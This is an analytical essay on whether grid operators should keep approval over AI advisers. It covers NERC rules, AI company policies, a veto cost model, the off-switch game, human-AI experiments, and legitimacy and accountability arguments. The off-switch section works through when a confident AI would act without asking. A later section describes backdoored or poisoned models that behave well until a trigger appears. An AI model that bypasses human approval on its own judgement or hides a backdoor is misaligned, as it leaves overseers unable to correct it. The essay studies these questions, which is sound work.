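The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for grid companies in the United States and much of Canada. Its most direct statement on AI advice is in a November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, which says the operator should have the final input. The white paper also warns that human involvement can become nominal, which is the gap between formal and real authority. Because the white paper is only guidance, a company that let an AI tool switch lines without approval would not break a rule by ignoring it, and a company that followed it could later stop.

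NERC's binding standards don't mention AI, but they do specify who must act when the grid is in trouble, and they mostly name organisations. NERC's *Transmission Operations* requires each transmission company to maintain reliability by acting itself or by issuing Operating Instructions. Power stations and local distribution companies must obey those instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements. *Reliability Coordination* places a similar duty to act on the coordinators who watch over wider areas.

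This wording applies differently to the two remedies from the hot afternoon. The company regroups the connections in a substation itself, and the standard doesn't specify that a person has to do it. Redispatch may require an order to another company's power station. NERC's glossary defines an Operating Instruction as a command by operating personnel, so the duty to obey arises when a person gives the order. An AI tool could therefore take over much of the switching without a change to the standard, but a person would still have to issue binding orders to other companies.

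The standard also adds to the pressure on an operator to accept a proposal. A company must not let the grid stay outside certain critical limits for longer than a set time, and once it finds that the grid has exceeded a limit, it must start its plan to bring the grid back within that limit.

One of the standard's requirements does give authority to operators personally. Companies must let them approve or refuse planned outages and maintenance of the equipment they use to monitor and control the grid. For example, an IT department needs the operator's consent to take the alarm system offline for an update during a storm. This protects the independent information operators need to exercise real authority. An operator might also use the requirement to block an ill-timed update of an AI adviser, if the adviser counts as part of the company's "monitoring and assessment capabilities", a phrase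 that predates such tools.

Another standard, NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials*, requires companies to staff their real-time positions with certified operators who have shown competence in areas such as emergency operations, protection and voltage control. Uncertified staff may do the work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who has "ultimate responsibility" for it. This rule applies to personnel, not AI advisers, and it gives the certified operator responsibility for the work, which is not the same as authority over it.

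Still, the staffing requirement is fully permanent by design. A company can't leave the desk empty just because its software has performed well for a decade. The requirement would end only if NERC revised the standard and FERC approved the change, as it approved the current version in 2018. The rule requires a competent person in the room but doesn't require that person to approve each action.

NERC has since turned to AI's electricity use. Its May 2026 guideline covers very large customers such as data centres. According to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026), it is voluntary and responds to cases in which such customers cut their demand, or made it oscillate, within seconds. That leaves operators almost no time to respond. The guideline isn't about AI recommendations, but if such events become common, more emergencies will be over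 before an operator could approve anything.

### Autonomy that the AI earns

The 2026 Singapore Consensus supports giving AI agents authority in steps. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote it after researchers, AI developers and government safety institutes met that May. Most of it concerns research priorities, but a companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Under Principle 10, people should decide at chosen points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, because they can't approve every action in a long chain. Organisations can relax approval where agents prove reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

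Under the principle, developers should base such changes on performance data rather than fix the level of autonomy in advance. But it sets no threshold, so a TSO could follow it and end approval for routine switching after two hundred good proposals, or after twenty thousand. It also names no action for which approval must remain. A Singapore government framework that Bengio and colleagues cite is more specific. It recommends human approval at checkpoints triggered by high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour or limits that the user has set. Load shedding would qualify at least because of its high stakes.

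Part of the case for relaxing approval requirements is approval fatigue, in which people who see many confirmation prompts start to accept them without scrutiny. Bengio and colleagues report that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both warned a US government consultation about this problem. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause this fatigue deliberately, or to give harmful actions harmless-looking summaries. Anthropic's measurements suggest that experienced users of its agents approve actions automatically more often, but also interrupt the agents more often. These users may have learned which actions need attention, or agents that act without case-by-case approval may need more interrupting. The two rates alone can't distinguish these explanations.

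Under Principle 8, people must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions "at any point", and the agent must have no means of tampering with the controls. Developers should build those controls outside the agent's reasoning process. Unlike Principle 10, Principle 8 has no provision for relaxing the requirement as the agent's record improves. Reversal is the hardest part to guarantee on a power grid, because nobody can undo a blackout.

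Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their principles cover agents that malfunction, or that somebody misuses or takes over, but not an agent that works exactly as built and pursues the wrong goal. This gap matters a good deal for earned autonomy, because such an agent might build up a long record of good decisions, and the autonomy that goes with it, before a case came up in which its goal and the TSO's diverged.

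For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in March and April 2026. One, from the energy sector, also expected to release people from the process gradually, though the study is about how organisations build software with AI rather than how they run grids. Bosch and colleagues had earlier published a five-level model in which organisations advance towards autonomy, but they now think that such a single scale hides too much. They propose that the authority an organisation gives to AI should fit its testing, its record-keeping, the skills of its staff and several other things, so the same degree of autonomy can be healthy in one organisation and dangerous in another.

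Another of their interviewees, a software architect for driver assistance systems, works to a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one failure in more than 11,000 years of continuous running. If a TSO set a threshold near that, no control room could confirm by observation that its tool had met it. The evidence would have to come from another source, such as simulation or formal analysis, and the TSO would have to trust that evidence as well.

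### What the AI companies would keep

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. As THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

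This doesn't commit Microsoft to human approval of every action. In the US consultation on AI agents, according to Bengio and colleagues, the company argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. The two positions are compatible, because a TSO could run a Microsoft model that always shuts down when ordered to but regroups substations without human approval.

In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a proposal on a larger scale, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). AI developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits would therefore move as evidence accumulated, but human control would stay fixed, since Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence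 than surrender that control. They were talking about control over AI as a whole, so it would be a stretch to infer a view on control-room approvals from their statement.

Anthropic ties its position to the present more openly. Its constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave. It gives very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight during the current period of AI development, because training is still imperfect and people can't yet verify whether an AI's values and judgement deserve more trust. Anthropic expects to allow more autonomous action as that trust grows. It considers irrevocable grants of high-stakes power to AI a much larger step that calls for extreme caution, and it wants to avoid taking that step now.

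The table sorts these rules and positions by what a good record would change.

| Rule or position | What people keep however good the record | What could pass to the AI, and on what condition | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The ability to oversee, override and stop | Action without approval, if oversight is proportionate; no record needed | Binding; applies to listed uses from December 2027 |
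| SB 833, last text | Real-time monitoring | Action without approval, if approval is "substantially disruptive" | Never became law |
| NERC white paper | The operator's final input, as a recommendation | Left to each company, since the paper doesn't bind | Guidance |
| NERC standards | Certified operators on shift; binding orders to other companies | The company's own switching; no condition stated | Binding |
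| Singapore Consensus | The power to pause, stop and reverse | Action without approval, as the agent proves reliable | Voluntary |
| Microsoft's draft code | Shutdown, and control ahead of finishing a task | Lower-impact actions, according to Microsoft's separate consultation response | Draft company policy |
| Altman and Brockman | Human control over AI as a whole | Greater capability, once developers show adequate safeguards | Proposal to other companies |
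| Anthropic's constitution | No approval right for good; strong caution about irrevocable power | Wider autonomy, as trust in AI's values and behaviour grows | Company policy |

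## Reasons for human authority that weaken as AI improves

An approval step lets people catch some of the AI's errors, which is the usual argument for keeping one, but it also lets them reject good advice. Whether it helps depends on how often each happens. As the AI improves, there are fewer errors to catch and more good advice to reject.

### What a veto adds and what it costs

Suppose an AI's proposal is right with probability *a*. The operator rejects a wrong proposal with probability *h* and a right one with probability *f*. Assume for now that rejecting a wrong proposal leads to a good outcome and rejecting a right one leads to a bad outcome. Without the operator, things go well with probability *a*. With the operator, they go well with probability

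*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

The veto therefore changes the success rate by (1 − *a*)*h* − *af*. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the veto helps only when (1 − *a*)*h* exceeds *af*.

In every row of the table, the same hypothetical operator catches half of the wrong proposals and refuses one right proposal in twenty, so *h* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.05. Only the AI changes between rows.

| AI is right (*a*) | Wrong proposals stopped, per 10,000 | Right proposals refused, per 10,000 | Change in success rate | Break-even cost of an uncaught error, in wrongful refusals |
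|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 500 | 450 | +0.5 points | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 495 | −4.45 points | 9.9 |
| 0.999 | 5 | about 500 | −4.95 points | 99.9 |

The last column matters because the two mistakes are seldom equally harmful. If an uncaught error does harm *C* and a wrongful refusal does harm *R*, the veto reduces total harm when (1 − *a*)*hC* exceeds *afR*. For that to hold, an uncaught error has to be more than 9.9 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal at *a* = 0.99, and more than 99.9 times as harmful at *a* = 0.999.

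For a switching proposal, that bar may be easy to meet, since a wrongful refusal might mean an hour of expensive redispatch, while an uncaught error might start a cascade that blacks out a city. But with load shedding, an operator who refuses a correct proposal to cut off one district may lose power across the whole region, so a wrongful refusal could do more harm than an uncaught error. On this argument alone, a TSO might keep the veto over switching and drop it for load shedding, though most people would expect the opposite.

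The operator also spends time checking every proposal, right or wrong. If this delay causes an average loss of *D*, the veto is worthwhile only when (1 − *a*)*hC* exceeds *afR* + *D*. Even a *D* of one hundredth of *R* raises the break-even ratio from 9.9 to 11.9 at *a* = 0.99, and from 99.9 to 119.9 at *a* = 0.999. A perfect operator, who catches every error and never refuses good advice, still causes the delay. The benefit of having that operator is (1 − *a*)*C*, which shrinks towards zero as the AI improves, while *D* stays the same.

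Better operators can keep the veto useful as the AI becomes more accurate. The relevant measure is the ratio of *h* to *f*, or how much likelier the operator is to reject a wrong proposal than a right one. If *h* were still 0.5 but the operator rejected only one right proposal in two hundred, the veto would prevent about as much harm as it caused at *a* = 0.99, assuming both kinds of error are equally harmful. Under the same assumption, an operator who refuses at random has *h* equal to *f* and helps only if the AI is wrong more than half the time.

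A TSO doesn't know any of these rates for certain. A tool that is right only 98.5% of the time would produce two hundred good proposals in a row about once in twenty tries, so such a run doesn't prove that a tool is close to perfect. The operator's *h* is harder to measure than *a*. At *a* = 0.999 and two hundred proposals a year, a wrong one turns up about once in five years, so the TSO would have to plant bad proposals in simulator exercises to find out how many its operators catch. The operator's *h* also changes over time, since people tend to check less as they come to rely on a good adviser.

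### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a well-known AI safety paper, models the same trade-off from the AI's side. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth *U* to the person, and switching off is worth zero. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain about *U*.

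A perfectly rational person allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Waiting for the person's decision is therefore never worse than acting, and it is strictly better if *U* could be either positive or negative. A robot with this uncertainty has a reason not to disable its off switch.

Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 7 on average, and waiting is worth 9. If the robot becomes more certain and the probabilities shift to 0.99 and 0.01, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9, so the advantage of waiting falls from 2 to 0.2.

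If the person instead has the error rates from the veto model, *h* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.05, waiting is worth 7.55 in the first case, which still beats acting. In the second case, waiting is worth about 9.3 and acting at once is worth 9.7, so a robot that cares only about the person's good would act without asking. This is the same calculation as in the veto model, with an uncaught error counted as twice as bad as a wrongful refusal.

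Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a smoother kind of human error, in which people go wrong mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting is

σ² × *S* − |μ| × *P*

where *S* is the average rate at which the person's probability of allowing the action rises with its value, and *P* is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from the person's knowledge. The second is what it would lose if the person overruled it at random. As the robot becomes certain, σ goes to zero and only the loss is left. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

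*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) uses a related model to prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person giving the orders is perfectly rational. The paper still recommends erring on the side of obedience for the time being, because a robot's model of what people want is bound to be wrong somewhere. If that model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot obeys less than it should. The German switching optimiser's objective had such a gap. Developers can find and close these gaps, so this reason for obedience also weakens as AI improves.

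The original game assumes that the person knows everything the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption and find that an AI that knows everything the person knows never needs to defer. If the person knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always defer. When each knows something the other doesn't, it may be best for the AI to ask in some situations and act alone in others. For example, an operator might know from a phone call that a maintenance crew is still working near a power line, which is a good reason for the AI to ask before energising it. That reason disappears once the crew reports through software that the AI can read.

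Garber and colleagues show that, in some cases, giving human operators more information makes it optimal for the AI to defer to them less. They also assume that asking the person has no downside, which the original result requires too. On a grid, asking takes minutes that may matter.

The argument can also fail because an AI might not value learning what people want, or might doubt that asking would teach it their real preferences, as Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. Deference can also be dangerous. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives the example of an AI that manages a city's electricity and defers to a single person on whether to shut it down. Many people could suffer or die if that person chose badly.

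These models describe what an AI would have reason to do if it could choose, but a TSO can install an approval step that the AI cannot bypass. The models are still relevant to that decision, because an AI that shared the TSO's aims exactly would recommend removing the step once it was sure enough and the operators were fallible enough. An overconfident AI would also recommend this, but too early, so somebody other than the AI has to judge whether its confidence is justified.

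### Experiments on people and AI together

The best-known collection of evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that statistically pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these systems are reasonably close to an approval step.

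Vaccaro and colleagues express the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

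One research team in the collection used the same experimental design on different tasks, each with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of the AI's answers. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI, which in the veto model means that their *h* is high and their *f* is low.

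The AI systems in those experiments are now outdated, and the loss may already have been shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023. But the same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to search the literature and extract the data from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

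Applying these averages to a control room requires some care because most of the experiments score every mistake equally or nearly so. A veto that lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if it stops a single proposal that would black out a region. The experiments therefore provide a good deal of evidence about *a*, *h* and *f*, but very little about *C* and *R*.

One remedy is to ask people only when the AI is likely to be wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 420 members of the public and GPT-5-mini, a small language model, on questions ranging from general knowledge to detecting deception. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the items. Perfect routing would have sent all of those items to people, but routing by stated confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference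 that was not statistically significant. The model was often as confident when wrong as when right, and on the deception tasks its confidence did not help predict whether it was right. The participants had no special training, so experts might well have done better.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose twenty cases, some of them with advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning followed wrong advice 30.4% of the time and right advice a little over 90% of the time, which gives an *h* of about 0.7 and an *f* of at most 0.09. Those who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses followed wrong advice between 63% and 80% of the time. So the way software presents its advice can change *h* a great deal, even among experienced specialists.

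GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it gave step-by-step reasoning. With those rates, the veto model predicts that the radiologists would improve on it by more than six points, but GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists. The prediction probably fails because the model assumes that rejecting wrong advice leads to a good outcome. A radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one, and an operator who rejects a bad switching plan has to find a better remedy before the line overheats. If operators manage this only half the time, their effective *h* is half of what a count of rejections would give.

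People who reject an AI's advice can be wrong more often than right. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians rejected the AI's advice in 104 of the 499 cases where it contradicted their first diagnosis. Their final diagnosis was right in only 31.7% of those 104 cases, compared with 95.9% of the cases where they accepted the advice. Doctors in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) disregarded correct suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of all cases, which suggests an *f* at least three times the 0.05 in the worked example.

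People also differ a lot in how well they use a veto. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation on bail. When they used that discretion, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had overruled it at random. The remaining 10% outperformed it in both accuracy and fairness, according to the working-paper version. An average over operators could hide a similar minority whose veto is worth keeping after their colleagues' vetoes have stopped improving decisions.

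### Does novelty ever run out?

A defender of human authority can accept all of this and reply that *a* describes only ordinary days. The worst grid failures happen on days unlike any in the training data, and there will always be such days. Sharma and Pursiainen defend a version of this view, arguing that surprise in a crisis is structural, meaning that better technology won't remove it. AI is built to handle uncertainty that statistics can represent, but some crises make sense only afterwards, and others never do. A small fault in a closely coupled system can also spread in ways nobody foresaw, and electricity is one of the systems from which failures spread to other infrastructure.

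Surprises will probably continue, because a power grid keeps acquiring new kinds of generators, customers and control software, and each change creates combinations that nobody has seen. But surprises justify human authority only if people handle them better than the AI does and someone recognises them when they come.

Recognizing novel situations matters because a veto over every proposal can do more harm than good when such situations are rare. Suppose 1% of proposals arise in novel situations, where the AI is right only half the time, and *a* is 0.99 otherwise. The operator from the worked example raises the success rate by 22.5 percentage points in the novel cases and lowers it by 4.45 points in the rest. Overall, the veto lowers it by about 4.2 points. A veto that applied only in novel situations would be well worth having, but Xu and colleagues' results show that an AI's confidence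 may reveal little about when it needs help.

The evidence on whether people do better is mixed. The most encouraging result comes from Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They tested their AI on the records of 6,928 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It improved on doctors' past decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 critical care physicians six complex decisions with the AI's flawed advice. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. Even weak advice seems to have prompted them to reconsider their own assessment.

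This is the purpose of a veto, and it shows that an excellent average can hide a group of cases in which people are badly needed. But even the complex cases were sepsis, which these physicians had trained for and treated. Operators don't have that advantage in an event that none of them has ever seen.

Other results are less favourable. In a 2021 experiment described in *Confirmation bias*, people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone on three difficult tasks with examples unlike those it had learned from. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians an AI that misclassified fictitious patients. The physicians struggled to learn from feedback that could have shown them the AI was wrong. An operator in a new kind of crisis has a similar task but less time, and must notice from a few fresh readings that a trusted tool no longer fits the situation.

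Sharma and Pursiainen credit people with advantages in interpreting context and reframing a problem, but concede that stress, overload and bias degrade human judgement in a crisis. Operators do sometimes improvise successfully, but those successes are easier to remember than the times when improvisation made things worse. An unprecedented event may also leave no time to improvise, as the Iberian blackout of 2025 did.

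None of these experiments involved an unprecedented event, and it is hard to see how one could. The possibility of such events therefore gives a TSO reason to be cautious about any record gathered on ordinary days. It is a weaker reason to prefer people, because nobody has measured any advantage people have in handling such events, and AI systems may also come to have it.

### Attacks and shared faults

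Deliberate attack is different because the attacker chooses when the AI goes wrong. Sharma and Pursiainen describe how an attacker could poison the data a model learns from, or implant a backdoor, so that the model works normally until a trigger appears. Such a model might make two hundred or two million excellent proposals, then recommend opening the wrong line on the coldest night of the year. Even a long record of good advice wouldn't be evidence against a backdoor, because the attacker would want the TSO to see good advice before the trigger appears. This reason for a check therefore doesn't weaken as *a* rises.

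The check may not have to be a person. An attacker who can corrupt the adviser may also be able to falsify the operator's screens or deceive the operator by telephone. Sharma and Pursiainen note that AI strengthens cyber defence as well as giving attackers more targets. To guard against a backdoor, a TSO needs a check that the attacker hasn't also compromised. That could be an operator with separate measurements, or a simple program that blocks any action that would breach the N-1 criterion.

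Faults shared by many copies of the same software raise a similar problem, even without an attacker. Suppose ten TSOs use ten unrelated advisers, each with an independent 1% chance of mishandling a particular storm. The chance that all ten fail together is one in 10²⁰. If all ten use the same model, that chance may be close to one in a hundred. Ten human operators in separate control rooms would make more mistakes in total, but they would be unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. Because interconnected grids rely on their neighbours for help, avoiding simultaneous failures could matter more than average accuracy.

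How much a person adds depends on whether they make different errors from the AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians who saw a wrong suggestion from the AI gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations. Physicians who never saw the suggestion made the same mistake in 19 of 47, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Some cases mislead people and AI alike, so the shared errors can't all be attributed to overreliance. Xu and colleagues found that people and AI differed more when trying to spot sabotage by an AI. People noticed warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while AI caught sabotage hidden in routine operations.

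Operators can also lose their independence without noticing. If the AI adviser and the operator both rely on the same wind forecast, their agreement adds little evidence, but it may feel like confirmation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the term "correlation neglect" for the failure to account for this overlap. In its model, the overlap and the neglect together determine whether the person, the AI or both in combination should decide.

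One way to protect independence is to let the operator decide before seeing the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses a scheme in which a person and an AI judge separately and a second person decides if they disagree. For a choice between two options, with independent errors, the scheme succeeds with probability

*p*ₕ*p*ₐ + *p*ₕ²(1 − *p*ₐ) + (1 − *p*ₕ)*p*ₐ*p*ₕ

where *p*ₕ is each person's accuracy and *p*ₐ the AI's. If all three are right 90% of the time, the scheme is right 97.2% of the time. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, it reaches 98.8%, slightly worse than the AI alone. Two independent people are a great help to an AI of about their own standard, and a slight hindrance to a much better one.

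The 99% in that calculation is an average over past cases, and a backdoor or a shared fault can make the AI fail in a case unlike any of them. A TSO could reasonably accept the loss of 0.2 points to protect against a failure that its records can't reveal. A second AI with a different design, training data and vendor might also provide that protection. Xu and colleagues warn that AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they monitor, so for now a person may be the more independent check. If developers learn to build AI systems that fail in reliably different ways, or to prove that a model contains no backdoor, the human operator will lose that advantage too.

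## Reasons that would hold even for a flawless adviser

Suppose a transmission system operator (TSO) has an adviser that predicts the grid perfectly. The adviser contains no backdoor and pursues exactly the objective its developers gave it, and everyone knows both facts. On a freezing evening, two power lines fail. Two districts, Harbour and Hill, will lose power until morning unless the TSO cuts off one of them within minutes. The adviser recommends cutting off Harbour and gives correct figures for what either choice would involve.

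| | Cut off Harbour | Cut off Hill |
|---|---|---|
| People without power | 60,000 | 25,000 |
| Length of the outage | 2 hours | 5 hours |
| Person-hours without power | 120,000 | 125,000 |
| Business losses | €6 million | €1 million |
| Earlier outages this year | 2 | 0 |

The forecast shows that doing nothing would be worse for both districts, so nobody needs to debate whether to cut one of them off. But the forecast alone can't determine which one. Harbour's outage would be shorter and total slightly fewer person-hours. Hill's would affect fewer people and cost businesses less, and Hill has had no outages this year. The adviser recommends Harbour only because its developers told it to minimise person-hours. If they had told it to minimise business losses, it would have recommended Hill from the same perfect forecast.

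In the veto model, the operator has no errors to catch in this forecast, so requiring approval can only add delay and wrongful refusals. If a person still has something to decide, the reason must be something other than accuracy.

### Legitimacy: who may choose the district

There is a serious case for letting the adviser choose. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher adapts it from the philosopher David Estlund's writing about rule by experts. If some outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and some people are better at recognising them, then public decisions would seem more legitimate when those people make them. A perfect adviser could take the experts' place in this argument.

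Estlund rejects the conclusion because the people affected by a decision must be able to understand and accept the reasons for it. Danaher extends the worry to "algocracy", government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part. A legitimate procedure has to let people participate in decisions and understand them, and growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, adds that competence alone gives nobody the right to exercise power. That right has to come from the people subject to the power, usually through a democratic process, because otherwise some people simply stand above others.

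Applied to the two districts, the argument for human authority runs as follows:

1. Even a perfect forecast doesn't settle which district should bear the burden.
2. Whoever chooses is exercising power over the residents and needs a public mandate, which good information alone can't provide.
3. The holder of that mandate has to make the choice when the case arises.
4. Therefore a person with a public mandate must approve each act of load shedding.

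Even if there is a correct answer about who should bear a burden, and a sufficiently advanced adviser would know it, people could not check that answer the way they can check a grid forecast against what the grid then does. Harbour's residents could accept every figure in the table and still object to counting person-hours. But if cutting off Harbour came out better on every line, few people would think the forecast left anything to decide.

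The need for a mandate is a strong requirement, but it has exceptions. People who judge a decision procedure only by its results would object that if cutting off Harbour really is best, its residents have no complaint about who chose it. Danaher replies that this view could justify cruelty to witnesses if cruelty produced more accurate verdicts. But a respectful process can also lead to a disaster, so Danaher weighs both procedure and results. Lazar also allows that the need for a mandate can be outweighed when enough is at stake. An operator who had no approved rule, and only minutes before both districts lost power, could rightly follow the adviser.

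The third premise is the weakest. A legislature or regulator could hold hearings on what should count, choose a rule, and let software apply it. Lazar's account allows this. Citizens must be able to establish that power over them is legitimate, but the authorities can show this for a whole decision system instead of for each decision. Which they should do depends on the stakes of a single decision and whether explaining each one is feasible. Lazar also counts clear rules, known in advance and applied consistently, among the signs of legitimate power, and an operator choosing between districts at night provides no clarity, advance notice or consistency.

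The operator also has no electoral mandate to choose, and may be biased by having family in Hill or by remembering which mayor complained most last time. Danaher cites the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who argues that automation can protect minorities from officials' hidden biases. Danaher doesn't fully endorse the argument, because programmers can build the same biases into software. But a regulator can at least inspect a written rule before the emergency.

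A defender of case-by-case approval can reply that rules approved in advance are often vague. If the regulator approves "minimise harm", whoever writes the software decides how many person-hours are worth a million euros. Lazar describes a similar problem in copyright. Governments gave online platforms immunity from liability if they promptly removed pirated material, and the platforms built software that removes too much because that is the cheap way to avoid liability. In Lazar's view, the platforms are rewriting copyright law without authorisation. A vendor could unintentionally rewrite a load-shedding policy in the same way.

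This is a reason to write a better rule. Danaher argues that people must be able to examine the factors behind a system's decisions, and that a general description of its purpose isn't enough. The rule must also be public. Lazar imagines a town that secretly appoints a thousand litter constables and keeps no record of it. The next day none of them can show that they have any authority, and Lazar concludes that the town failed to give them any. A TSO that kept its order of disconnection secret, perhaps to avoid helping attackers, would have a similar problem.

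Danaher doubts that human review can solve the problem of algorithms too complex for people to follow, because reviewers would depend on specialists to explain the software, and rule by algorithm would become rule by experts. In load shedding, though, the forecast, which is complex, can be separated from the choice, which needs a mandate. The adviser may need millions of calculations to forecast what would happen in Harbour, but the rule for choosing can be as short as "spare hospitals, then take turns", and residents can argue about it without understanding the forecast. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply to Danaher, gives some support to this separation by arguing that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations towards the public.

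The legitimacy argument therefore supports human authority over the rule, including the power to change it, but not over each action taken under it. So the order in which customers lose power is a strong candidate for a reserved decision. But if a storm has forced thousands of Hill's residents into emergency shelters in Harbour, a rule about taking turns may no longer serve its purpose. Somebody then has to decide whether the rule still applies, and the public body can name that person in advance too.

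### Accountability: who answers for the outage

Suppose the TSO cuts off Harbour, and a resident who depends on a breathing machine at home ends the evening in hospital. The family wants to know who decided this and what will happen to them if the decision was wrong. An argument for human approval starts from that demand:

1. When someone exercises power in a way that harms people, somebody must be able to explain the decision and face a sanction if it was wrong.
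2. An AI adviser can't be that somebody.
3. A person who approves the action can be.
4. Therefore a person must approve each act of load shedding.

Even when the adviser is flawless, the family can still demand an answer, because they can't know that the decision was sound until someone explains it. As Lazar points out, people who don't know how others make decisions about them have to assume a substantial chance that the process is unreliable. An accurate forecast also doesn't settle whether counting person-hours was fair, or whether the TSO should have built another power line years ago. Much of what the family can demand an answer for was decided long before the evening of the outage.

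It is harder to say whether an AI could itself answer for a decision. It could probably explain the choice of Harbour more fully than a tired operator. The TSO could restrict, retrain or replace it, and a future AI might have interests that a penalty could harm. Courts already fine companies, so an entity doesn't have to be human to be penalised.

A fine on a company works, however, because it affects owners and managers who have something to lose. Retraining an AI adviser corrects its behaviour but doesn't hold it to account. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* suggests that algorithmic decision-makers aren't subject to the relevant obligations at all. If so, standards designed for human rulers may not apply to algorithms, which is the paper's objection to Danaher. But the TSO and the regulator still have obligations to Harbour's residents, whatever software they use.

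So even a flawless adviser can't answer for its decisions, however long its record of correct forecasts. That might change if AI systems came to have duties and something to lose. Even then, somebody would have to judge the AI and impose the penalty, and Harbour's residents would have gained very little if only other AI systems could do that.

The hardest step to justify is the one from "somebody must answer" to "the operator must approve". Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people with limited control over an automated system are blamed for its failures. The nearest operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

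Elish's first example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. No instrument showed the operators the water level directly, so they had to infer it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Yet within two weeks, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission that investigated found systemic problems but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

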